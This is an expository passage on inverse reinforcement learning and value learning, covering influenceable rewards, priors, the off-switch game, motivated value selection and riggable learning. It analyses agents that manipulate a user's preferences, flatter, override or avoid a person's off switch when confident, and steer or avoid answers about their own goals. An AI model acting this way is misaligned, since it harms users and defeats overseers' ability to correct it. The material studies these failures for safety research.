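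Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. The learner can then estimate the dynamics from what happens and use them as the person's beliefs. The assumption of rational expectations failed at the bookshop, but it is easy to miss in "model-free" methods, which learn rewards directly from records of states, actions and next states, without building an explicit model of the dynamics. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still implicitly assume rational expectations. At the bookshop, such a method would treat the closed door as what she had expected.

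Learning beliefs is easier if the rewards are known. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, who choose where to aim each serve. We can reasonably assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, though few everyday activities have such an obvious reward. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers inferred how players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. They concluded that distorted beliefs explained the players' suboptimal choices.

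Observing a person in two environments helps a learner infer their values only if the learner knows what the person believes about both. Otherwise, the second environment may only add a second set of errors.

If the robot can talk, the easiest solution may be to tell her that the shop is closed. If she then turns round, she probably wanted a book. Psychologists use a similar test to distinguish goals from habits. In an experiment that Abel and Ho describe, researchers move the water in a maze. If a rat soon stops going to the old location, they take this as evidence that it was pursuing a goal. The robot could also ask her whether she thinks the shop is open.

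### What the learner leaves out of the state

A man walks to the station every morning. The path through the park is worth 3 more to him than the main road, so he takes it about 95% of the time when the park gate is open. But the gate is locked on 40% of mornings, and the learner doesn't record this. It sees him in the park on 57% of mornings and infers that the path is worth only 0.29 more to him than the road. A robot using this estimate would wrongly decide against getting the gate unlocked if the trouble of doing so counted as 1 on the same scale.

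Tran and colleagues warn that a flexible reward function can absorb the effects of congestion, recording errors, the way researchers select trips, and unavailable options like this one. The learned reward may still predict his average route well as long as the gate is locked as often as before. Habits, memories and private information cause a further problem because they affect his next choice but are missing from the recorded state. One warning sign is that his past choices help predict his next one even when the recorded state is the same. For example, if the gate stays locked for a week at a time, his trips along the road will come in runs.

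Economists interpret softmax choice as the result of an omitted state. In the models that Rawat and Rust review, a person always picks the best option, but her reward includes a part that varies between occasions and that only she can see. If these parts are independent and follow the extreme value distribution, her choices follow the softmax formula exactly. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning uses much the same formula but treats the randomness as error.

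Whether a robot should choose for a person can depend on why her choices vary. Suppose A is worth 1 on average, B is worth 0, and a woman picks A 73% of the time. If her choices of B are mistakes, she gets an average of 0.73 by choosing for herself, and a robot that always gives her A raises this to 1. If she picks B when she has a good reason to, choosing for herself is worth ln(e + 1), or about 1.31, and always giving her A makes her worse off. Her choices look the same in both cases, so the robot has to learn something about her reasons.

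### When the values themselves change

Some omitted states are internal to the person. She may be tired, or she may have changed her mind, possibly because of the agent's actions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) covers these cases with a dynamic reward MDP, which adds a cognitive state θ to the standard MDP. This state includes the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person evaluates things. Each θ has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

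In their main example, a system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer who rates them at +100. If a learner assumes that his values are fixed and averages his first ten ratings, it gets (−100 + 9 × 100)/10 = 80 and concludes that he likes conspiracy theories, even though Bob would never have wanted to see them when he started using the system.

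Enlarging the state corrected the goal inferred for the mother, but it doesn't settle what the system should do for Bob. Once θ is part of the state, the learner can predict both of his reactions. An ordinary MDP still needs a single reward for showing him a conspiracy theory when he is a believer, and that reward is +100 by his present standards and −100 by his earlier ones. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. The ambiguity remains even when all these reward functions are known, as they assume, so better inference alone can't remove it.

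The designer therefore has to choose whose evaluation counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | The agent gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging everything | Her earlier objections to influence don't count |
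| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can prevent her from changing her mind |
| Natural shifts reward | The person she would have become without the agent | It gives no credit for helping her improve on that, and can still favour influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the agent mustn't alter how her values develop | The agent may be able to do very little |
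| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring the future | Some influence pays off immediately |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of values she could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy |

Real-time reward can favor changing a person, even though it seems attractive because it respects the person experiencing each moment. Over three steps, showing Bob conspiracy theories yields a reward of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and every further step adds another 100. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and a permanent, predictable change from one to the other. If the agent can get a higher long-run average reward after changing the person than it could without changing her, then every optimal policy changes her once the planning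 horizon is long enough. Shortening the horizon isn't a complete solution, since clickbait attracts attention immediately and loses the user's trust only later.

Using the initial values doesn't remove the incentive either. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to become a poet but would dislike being one. An assistant that maximises his initial reward function urges him to become a poet and keeps encouraging him afterwards, even though he then rates every step at −10. If the system had met Bob when he was already a believer, the same objective would have led it to keep him a believer.

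Developers can make this choice without noticing when they pick a training method. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to maximising real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment. Standard RLHF for language models comes closer to maximising final reward, because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. These comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions, but they plausibly explain why such systems sometimes learn to flatter. An agent that is still learning someone's values can have a similar incentive to influence what it learns.

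Under the ParetoUD objective, a policy is acceptable only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under each of the person's possible reward functions. The objective selects an acceptable policy whose score under one reward function can't be raised without lowering its score under another. This allows influence that the person would welcome under any of those reward functions. For Bob, however, the only acceptable policy is to do nothing. The same would be true if the numbers described someone who hates the idea of going to the gym but would love it after the first visit, even though many people would want a friend to drag them there. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story in this way can reverse our judgement while leaving the mathematics the same, so a designer can't tell from the model alone which kind of influence is acceptable.

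## What the prior over values decides

To compare two candidate reward functions, a learner can divide Bayes' rule for one by Bayes' rule for the other. The constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 cancels, which leaves

P(R₁ | data) / P(R₂ | data) = [P(data | R₁) / P(data | R₂)] × [P(R₁) / P(R₂)]

The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio. If each possible observation is equally likely under both reward functions, that ratio is always 1 and the posterior odds stay equal to the prior odds. At the fork in the path, a softmax chooser with β = 1 goes left 73% of the time whether she likes the view from the left path or the garden at its end. A robot that considers only these two explanations and starts by giving the garden a 20% probability will still give it 20% after watching her for ten years.

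The 20% matters once someone reroutes the paths. Going left is then worth 1 more than going right if she likes the view, and 9 less if she likes the garden. If the probability that she likes the garden is p, going left is worth (1 − p) − 9p, or 1 − 10p, more on average. The robot takes her left if p is below 0.1 and right if it is above, and nothing it saw on the old paths changes p.

### Where the prior fades and where it stays

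When two reward functions predict different behaviour, the prior's influence fades as the robot observes more choices. In the earlier example with options A and B, each choice of A multiplies the odds on goal 1 by e, and each choice of B divides them by e. If goal 1 is true, the logarithm of the odds rises by about 0.46 per choice on average. A robot that initially gives goal 1 a probability of one in a thousand then needs about 15 choices to reach even odds. One that starts at one in a million needs about 30, only 15 more, although its prior is a thousand times smaller.

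| Question about a person's values | Can evidence overrule the prior? |
|---|---|
| Which of two options she prefers, if she often chooses between them | Yes, usually quickly |
| How strongly she prefers it, if she is a softmax chooser with a known β | Yes, but slowly if she rarely picks the worse option |
| Whether she values a path or the place it leads to | Only if the paths or her patience change |
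| How much she values something nobody could influence, such as a dry day | Not from her behaviour, though perhaps from her answers |
| Whether a regular lapse is a mistake or a preference | Not if both accounts predict the same behaviour |

The effect of a prior over values is permanent only if the robot is limited to evidence that can't correct it. Asking people a new kind of question can provide evidence about values that watching them could never settle. The robot also has a prior over how its environment works, but it can correct that prior from its own experience.

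### No neutral starting point

A designer who doesn't want to prejudge anyone's values might give every reward function the same weight. Suppose a woman lives in a town where swimming is the only activity. She can stay for good, or move for good to a town where she can climb or sail each day. A robot with this prior treats every reward between −1 and 1 as equally likely, for each activity and for the day of the move. If she is patient enough that a single day hardly matters, she will live wherever her favourite activity is. Each of the three activities is equally likely to be her favourite, so the robot assigns a probability of two thirds to her moving.

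The robot could instead give equal weight to each policy. There are four policies, because she either stays or moves, and in the second town she would either climb or sail. Two of them involve moving, so the probability that she moves is now one half. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses an environment with this structure to prove that equal weight on rewards can put unequal weight on behaviour. There, one of the four policies gets a sixth of the weight instead of a quarter.

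The two priors also lead to different posteriors. If a neighbour who is right 60% of the time reports that she stayed, the robot that started with equal weight on policies is 60% confident that she did, while the robot that started with equal weight on rewards is only 43% confident. The robots would agree if they observed directly whether she stayed.

Suppose the robot gives equal weight to every reason she might have for going left at the fork. If its list has two reasons, the path and the garden, the garden gets a probability of 1/2, and after the rerouting the robot takes her right. If the designer instead splits the appeal of the path into eleven features, such as the view, the shade and the birdsong, each of which could be worth 1 to her, the garden gets 1/12 and the robot takes her left. Watching her on the old paths would not correct either probability.

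Lazzati and Metelli propose a prior that is even over behaviour. It limits how valuable any state can be and how much worse any action can be than the best one, rather than limiting the rewards themselves, and spreads the weight evenly within those limits. Every deterministic policy then gets the same weight in the environment where the demonstrations take place. But they prove that the same prior can be uneven in a different environment, which is where the robot will need it. They use the prior as a tool for choosing a policy when nothing else is known, and don't claim that people's rewards follow it. This use seems fair as long as nobody mistakes the result for a discovery about the person.

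### Averaging over rewards that look alike

Ramachandran and Amir proved that an agent minimizes expected regret by planning with the mean reward function. Lazzati and Metelli apply this result to the set of reward functions that fit a person's behaviour equally well. They call the mean of this set the reward centroid, which has a simple formula under their prior.

In Cao and colleagues' formula, each reward function that fits a softmax chooser is the logarithm of her policy, divided by β, plus terms that depend on the value v(s) of each state. The prior spreads each v(s) evenly around 0, so the v terms average to 0 and only the logarithm of her policy, divided by β, remains. For someone who always acts optimally, the centroid in each state she visits is 1 for the action she takes and 0 for the others.

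The centroid therefore records little more than her habits. That is enough for planning in the original environment if the human model is right, but at the rerouted fork the centroid favours the left path by 1, as if she liked the view. This result comes from the prior, under which no place is worth more than any other on average, and from the names of the actions. If the designer had called them "to the garden" and "to the hall" instead of "left" and "right", the same method would have taken her to the garden.

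Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same tendency. In a 10 × 10 grid, they reversed the effect of every arrow, so that "left" moved the agent right. The agent that planned with the centroid still tried to repeat the demonstrated arrows as far as possible. This might suit a demonstrator who cared about the movements themselves, such as a dancer, but not one who was trying to reach a particular place. As Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge, Fu and colleagues had already shown in 2017 that the logarithm of a policy can be a poor reward function in new environments.

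Adding demonstrators can shrink the set of candidate reward functions but never enlarge it. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume a known limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour, and keep only the reward functions consistent with every limit. But no demonstrator rules out a constant reward, and Kim and colleagues still need a rule for choosing within the set. They adopt an idea related to the centroid.

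### Planning for the worst

A cautious agent could instead choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. At the rerouted fork, going left risks a regret of 9 and going right risks a regret of 1. This agent therefore goes right even if it gives the garden a probability of 5%, whereas an agent that maximised the average would go left.

Worst-case choice ignores the probabilities in the prior, but it depends heavily on which reward functions the prior includes. Suppose the designer adds the possibility that the woman hates both the right path (−21) and the garden (−20). On the old paths, going left is still worth 1 more than going right, so her behaviour doesn't rule this out. After the rerouting, going right would have a regret of 41, so the cautious agent goes left instead of right. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which every policy has infinite worst-case regret unless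 the size of rewards is limited. The designer must therefore choose a limit, and that choice can determine what the agent does.

Caution has a clearer role when the robot knows which part of its reward function nobody has tested. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, describe an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. She forgets about lava because there is none where she tests it. Their method treats what she wrote as evidence about what she wants:

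P(written reward | R) ∝ exp(β × average value under R of the behaviour it produces in the training environment)

The training environment contains no lava, so Alice's choice is equally probable under reward functions that differ only in their score for lava. Given the other scores, the robot's posterior for the lava score therefore equals its prior, whatever she chose.

Suppose the prior gives lava a reward of −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability, and crossing it saves two steps that each have a reward of −1. A robot that plans with the mean reward values lava at 0, so it crosses to save 2. A robot that plans for the worst case values crossing at −8 (−10 plus the 2 saved), so it goes round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined their inference with risk-averse planning, and in simulations this substantially outperformed taking the written reward literally. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse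 Reward Design* (2023) lists several risk-averse planning methods, including maximising the worst-case reward of each state or of a whole path, and comparing each state's reward with that of a chosen baseline.

By contrast, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) infers one reward function from several written for different environments and plans with the posterior mean, but acknowledges that this ignores the remaining uncertainty. Mindermann and colleagues also planned with the posterior mean in their tests, and relied on further questions to reduce the uncertainty. When someone is available to answer, asking is usually better than planning cautiously, because a risk-averse robot avoids unfamiliar ground whether it is lava or harmless pavement.

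### How the prior governs deference

Uncertainty about values can also give an agent a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a person who knows what the action is worth to her either allows the action or switches the robot off, an outcome worth 0.

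*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) considers an action that is good with probability p and bad otherwise. Let the good case be worth 2 and the bad case −1. Acting at once is worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average. Deferring to a person who never errs is worth 2p, because she stops the action whenever it is bad. If she decides wrongly one time in ten, deferring is worth 0.9 × 2p − 0.1 × (1 − p) = 1.9p − 0.1.

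| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a faultless person | Defer to someone who errs one time in ten | Best choice in the last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −0.91 | 0.06 | −0.04 | Switch itself off |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.85 | Defer |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.23 | Defer |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.61 | Act at once |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a faultless person is always at least as good as acting, whatever the robot believes. With the fallible person, the robot overrides her once p exceeds 9/11, or about 0.82. Two robots that face the same person with the same evidence can therefore treat her off switch differently if their designers gave them different priors.

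Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also work out the case in which the robot's belief about the value of the action is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of deferring = σ² × (average rate at which approval rises with value) − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess)

More uncertainty raises the first term for a given rate, and a stronger opinion in either direction tends to raise the second. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its variance matched that of the correct posterior. A robot with too little uncertainty is hard to correct, but one with too much is ineffective, so it would be a mistake to make the robot as uncertain as possible. Deference isn't always desirable either. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch.

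In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that this undermines the game's purpose. In his version, an assistant may book a hotel whose value to Alice it considers equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and deferring to Alice is worth 40.5 if her answer is never misleading. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, because the assistant misheard her or she is deceiving herself, the assistant does better by booking without asking. For any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident prior also makes booking without asking the better choice.

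Neth accepts that an assistant with a reasonable prior is right to book, since a rejection would then probably be an error. But the agent was made uncertain because people can't write down the right reward function, and he sees no reason to expect the right prior to be easier to write down. This seems to be his most important objection, because if he is right, the original difficulty remains.

His other objections concern whether an agent would value learning at all. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Agents that give special weight to bad outcomes sometimes prefer not to know. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should allow for errors in its own updating. Even an agent that values learning may not defer. If Alice's answers mislead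 2% of the time, the assistant loses nothing by listening to her, but it will book whatever she says.

Asking may also lower the payoff. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) examines how a penalty for sending a message affects the best strategy. In the game above, asking even a faultless person improves the result by only 0.1 when p is 0.9, so the robot would act alone if the penalty were any larger. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose utility doesn't depend on the task. Stopping would then depend less on the robot's estimate of the task's value, but the designers would have to set the value of obeying the command instead of leaving the robot to infer it.

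### When the prior excludes the truth

If a reward function has a prior probability of zero, multiplying by the likelihood leaves it at zero, whatever the person does. Suppose a robot can set the heating to low, medium or high, and assumes that its owner's reward rises or falls in a straight line with the temperature. No such line makes medium better than both low and high. The owner asks for medium every day. The robot models her as a softmax chooser, so it finds her requests most probable if the line is flat. Each request makes it more confident that she doesn't care about the temperature, so it sets the heating to low to save energy.

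*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an abstract version of this case, in which a robot receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. If the robot's model is correct, planning with the posterior mean does at least as well on average as obeying every order, and does better whenever the person makes mistakes that the robot can learn to recognise. But the robot's estimate is guaranteed to approach the truth only if the prior gives the truth some weight. A robot whose model lacks some of the features a person cares about obeys less often than it should, and may do worse than one that always obeys. Neth cites this paper and a 2018 paper by Carey as showing that misspecified models can lead to failures of deference.

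Milli and colleagues also find a possible warning sign that a robot's list of features is incomplete. A robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate should follow a person's first order in nearly every case, so if its estimate often favors disobeying first orders, the robot can suspect missing features and become more obedient. Misjudging how rational the person is doesn't change the robot's actions under the maximum-likelihood estimate, but it can under the posterior mean.

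One remedy is to make the prior broad enough to include the true values. The results on obedience partly support this, since a robot with extra, irrelevant features obeys more often and still achieves more reward than a blindly obedient one. In the heating example, allowing curved reward functions would solve the problem. If the designer is unsure which features matter, including too many is probably safer than including too few.

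But a broader prior doesn't help the agent distinguish between reward functions that predict the same behaviour. It tends to add more of them, as in the example of the woman who might hate the garden, and their relative weights still come from the prior. The weights also become harder to choose as the list grows. An infinite list can't give every entry the same positive probability, so some reward functions must start with more weight than others, for instance because they have shorter descriptions.

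*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that even a prior over every possible utility function would be too narrow. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no single ranking of outcomes is correct, and neither is any utility function in the prior. In Spizzirri's view, keeping several scores instead of one only postpones the problem, because the agent must eventually pick one action. If Berlin is right, an agent whose posterior settles on a single utility function is confident about something that doesn't exist. However, people with incommensurable values also have to pick one action, so the argument counts more against a uniquely correct choice than against learning which choices a person would find acceptable.

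## Learning values while acting on them

When an agent pursues its goal while still learning what the goal is, its actions affect which evidence it gets. It can ask one person rather than another, wait until someone is tired to ask them, or not ask at all. When some goals are easier than others, the agent may expect a higher score if it ends up with an easy one.

### Cake or death

Armstrong (2015) calls this problem motivated value selection in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. His example, first described in his blog post *Cake, or death!*, borrows from an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent gives a 50% probability to the goal of baking cakes and 50% to the goal of killing people. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 under the matching goal. Before acting, it can ask its programmer without penalty which goal is right, and the answer will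 remove its uncertainty.

If the agent doesn't ask, its best option is to cause three deaths, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will learn which option is right and then either make one cake or cause three deaths, for an expected value of (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so it should ask.

In the naive version of the problem, the agent judges its later actions by its present values. It currently values a cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5, so asking appears to be worth (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1, less than the deaths, and it doesn't ask. This error, which is easy to make in the mathematics, comes from weighting each goal by its probability given the present evidence instead of the whole history, including the answer. Dewey's formula for a value learner avoids this by using the whole history.

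But Dewey's formula doesn't rule out the sophisticated version. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer would say "cake", but its probabilities change only when someone actually says so. If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't, both goals stay at 50% and causing three deaths is still worth 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. If its options were three cakes or one death, asking would raise the expected value from 1.5 to 3, so the agent would give up almost 1.5 to hear the same answer.

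Here, free information lowers the agent's expected value from 1.5 to 1. This never happens to an ordinary Bayesian agent, and it is a sign that this agent is partly choosing its goal rather than discovering it.

### Beliefs that should not drift

A forecaster who knows that she will give rain an 80% chance tomorrow morning should give it an 80% chance now. Armstrong proposes the same rule for values, under the name "conservation of expected ethics":

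average of P(U | answer) over the possible answers = P(U), whatever the agent does

The agent's probability that cake is the goal can still go from 50% to 0% or 100%, but the agent must consider those two outcomes equally likely. If it is certain that the programmer would say "cake", it must already believe that cake is the goal.

An agent that treats the goal as a fixed fact, and correctly models how its own actions affect the evidence, follows this rule automatically. Problems arise when the human model leaves out something the agent does. In the earlier example with options A and B, the robot starts at even odds, and the answer "A" raises its probability for goal 1 to 0.73. Suppose it can also ask a leading question, to which people say "A" 90% of the time whatever they want. If the robot can predict this but still interprets "A" as an ordinary answer, it expects to fetch A 90% of the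 time and to value it at 1.46. It therefore rates the leading question at 1.42 and the ordinary one at 1.23. The leading question is actually worth only 1, the same as not asking, because the answer gives no information about the goal. With the right human model, the robot would know this.

Armstrong mentions other ways to get a convenient answer, such as choosing whom to ask, using ambiguous language, and bribing or threatening people. Unlike the influence on Bob's preferences in the earlier example about conspiracy theories, these can work without changing what anyone values.

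Keeping each goal's average probability fixed is not quite enough to stop an agent from avoiding information about its goal. Suppose cake and death are equally likely to be the right thing to make. The agent can make three of one or one of the other, and it will find out which is easier before it acts. As things stand, it will make three of the easier one, worth 1.5 on average. If a reliable source told it that the right goal is whichever one is harder, it would make only one item, worth 1, so it would rather not be told. Yet the statement favors neither cake nor death, and both goals keep an average probability of 50%.

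Armstrong therefore requires the average to stay fixed both overall and given any fact, such as "death is easy". If the agent knows what the source would say, it must already give the death goal no probability in the case where death is easy, so it gains nothing by refusing to listen. He admits that it is unclear how to build such an agent, and that the requirement may be too strong to be useful.

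His alternative is to compensate the agent for changes in its values. When its utility function changes from u to v, a constant is added:

new utility = v − (expected v after the change) + (expected u without the change)

For example, a robot that expects to score 10 as a cook and 4 as a cleaner receives a bonus of 6 when its owner makes it a cleaner. It expects 10 either way, so it has no reason to prevent the change or bring it about. But it also has no reason to prepare for the change, so while it is still a cook, it would pour away all the detergent if that made dinner even slightly better. Armstrong also notes that such an agent may not protect the mechanism that updates its values, and may build other agents that lack it.

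### One learning process, three verdicts

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) treats the problem more generally. "Online" means that the agent learns and acts at the same time. The paper defines a learning process as a rule that gives the probability of each reward function after any complete history of actions and observations. The agent maximises the same quantity as Dewey's value learner.

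A learning process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on which environment the agent is in. In symbols, some P(R | μ) exists such that, for every history h,

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where μ runs over the possible environments. The agent can find out which environment it is in, but it can't change what that environment implies about the reward.

A process is unriggable if, at every point in the history, the agent's choice of policy from then on doesn't affect the average reward function it expects to end up with. Otherwise, it is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

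In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the goal that parent names. Being a banker is worth 10 under the banker reward function, and being a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor reward function. The child's prior over what the parents will say determines how this process is classified.

| What the child expects | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
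|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the first case, the parents' shared opinion is a fact about the world, and the child can learn it from either parent. In the third, the child's choice of whom to ask determines the career, and the child will ask the mother.

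In the second case, no fact about the environment determines the child's reward function, even though neither parent is more likely than the other to say "banker". Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the child becomes certain that banking is correct. This environment is still possible after that answer, so banking must be correct in it. If the child instead asks the father and hears "doctor", the same reasoning shows that medicine must be correct in this environment, which contradicts the first result.

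### How an unbiased process can still go wrong

Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a game of chess, and normally the agent receives a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The process is unriggable because the agent has a 50% chance of ending up with the reward for a white victory whether or not it makes the swap.

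The agent should still make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Against an equally strong opponent, and ignoring draws, the swap raises its expected reward from 0.5 to nearly 1. As with the statement about the hard goal, the average stays the same while the connection between the goal and another fact changes, in this case which side the agent plays.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that has the same average reward function after every history and leads to the same optimal behaviour.

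The constructed process may involve odd goals. In one version for the child who considers all four combinations equally likely, the correct reward is 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward if both parents would say "banker". If they would disagree, it is half the banker reward plus half the doctor reward. After the mother says "banker", the two cases are equally likely, and their average is exactly the banker reward. But the first case penalises success as a doctor, which neither parent suggested. An agent with an unriggable process therefore acts as if it were learning a fact, but its designers may not have had that fact in mind.

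### Giving up reward for certain

With a riggable process, an agent may choose a policy that is worse than another under every reward function it is considering. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother lowers the score by 1 under both reward functions. Asking her gives a score of 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker, and asking the father gives a score of 1 as a doctor. The child therefore asks the mother, although asking the father would score 1 higher under either reward function.

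The formal definition is strict. A policy sacrifices reward with certainty if another policy is guaranteed to do better under every reward function the process could select. Armstrong and colleagues prove two results about such policies:

- If the process is unriggable, the optimal policy never sacrifices reward with certainty.
- A process is riggable if and only if its reward functions can be relabelled so that the optimal policy does.

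The first result holds because each reward function has a benchmark that the better policy always beats and the worse one always misses. If both policies lead to the same average reward function, the average benchmark is also the same for both, so the worse policy can't score higher. It could do so only by changing which reward function the agent is likely to end up with.

Relabelling replaces each reward function with another while leaving the structure of the learning process unchanged. The second result therefore implies that nothing in the learning process prevents a riggable agent from giving up reward, and that whether it does so depends on the reward functions involved.

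### Three failures in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the child's problem on a small grid. Money lies one square north of the agent and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. The banker reward function gives 10 for collecting the money, the doctor reward function gives 1 for collecting the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 each turn. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer settles the goal. Unlike the child, the agent can also act without asking, and it then keeps a 50% probability on each goal.

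The researchers compared this standard agent with one whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked, and they measured true reward by that goal. Both agents learned their policies by trial and error.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | True reward | The other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
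| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, then obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, either equally likely | Asks the father, then obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent already knows that the mother will say "banker". But knowing this doesn't change its goal, so it spends four extra turns fetching her answer. Going straight to the money would be better under both reward functions.

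In the second case, the agent knows that either parent would say "doctor", and that answer would limit its reward to less than 1. If it doesn't ask, it keeps a 50% probability on the banker goal and values the money at 5. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it has no reason to listen, even though it is uncertain about its goal.

The process is unriggable in the third case, so the agent can't push the answer towards "banker". It asks the nearer parent, which saves two turns. This does no harm when the parents agree, but they disagree half the time, and then the agent gets a true reward of −0.3, which brings the average down to 2.45.

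That last number depends on treating the mother as the authority. If the father's answer were the correct one, the standard agent would earn the full 5.2. The first two failures are more serious, because the agent knows in advance what the parents would answer and ignores it. In the second, both parents would even give the same answer.

### Learning what people would have said

The agent that did better in the gridworld used a counterfactual learning process. The paper explains the idea with three instructions about an envelope. The first is to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, which the agent can't affect. The second is to maximise the one that will be in the envelope an hour from now, which the agent can write itself. The third is to maximise the one that would have been in the envelope an hour from now if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent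 can still write in the envelope, but its message is no evidence about what would otherwise have been there.

A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by picking a default policy, such as "go straight to the mother". For each possible environment, the correct reward function is then whatever the original process would have produced if the agent had followed the default policy. The agent is free to act differently because its actions no longer affect which reward function is correct.

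However, the designer has to choose the default, and in the gridworld this choice determines which parent has authority when they disagree. The agent also needs a good model of what would have happened. After a year of helping someone, it would have to estimate what she would have said without its help. Relying on this estimate rules out manipulation, but it could also make the agent disregard a change of mind that came from learning something useful from it.

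The repair also makes correction harder. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process that people can modify while it is running will be riggable. Designers who want an unriggable process must therefore decide many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". But a major reason for involving people during learning is that they can correct the reward function when the agent finds an unintended way to score highly. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for processes that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and modify.

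Another repair is to add an algebraic correction to the learned reward function so that its average is the same whichever action the agent takes. Suppose the default is to ask the mother, and everyone knows that she would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". The correction then turns the father's "doctor" into "banker". This removes the incentive to choose between the parents, but only by making the father's answer irrelevant.

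A simpler option is to finish learning before the agent acts. *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes learning the reward separately from the policy, so that people can inspect it, edit it and reuse it with other models. The agent then can't steer what is learned, but it also can't learn from situations that nobody anticipated unless people resume the learning.

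### Mistakes that teach too late

Even an agent with no incentive to steer its learning can do permanent damage while it learns. Suppose a robot clearing an attic finds a box of old letters. If it throws them out, it may soon learn from its owner's reaction how much they meant to her, but it can't get them back.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state a trap if reaching it makes regret grow in proportion to time from then on. For example, a machine might have two buttons, one that earns a reward of 1 each time the agent presses it and one that breaks the machine for good. If the agent doesn't know which is which, no algorithm can guarantee a good result, because either button could be the one that breaks the machine, and pressing neither earns nothing.

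Most performance guarantees in reinforcement learning rely on assumptions that avoid this problem. Some require that there are no traps. Others require that time is divided into episodes, and that after each one either the environment is reset or earlier mistakes no longer count. Algorithms that keep exploring at random will eventually enter every trap they encounter. That may be fine in a simulator, but not in surgery or on a spacecraft if no simulation captures all the details that matter.

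### Handing a choice to an adviser

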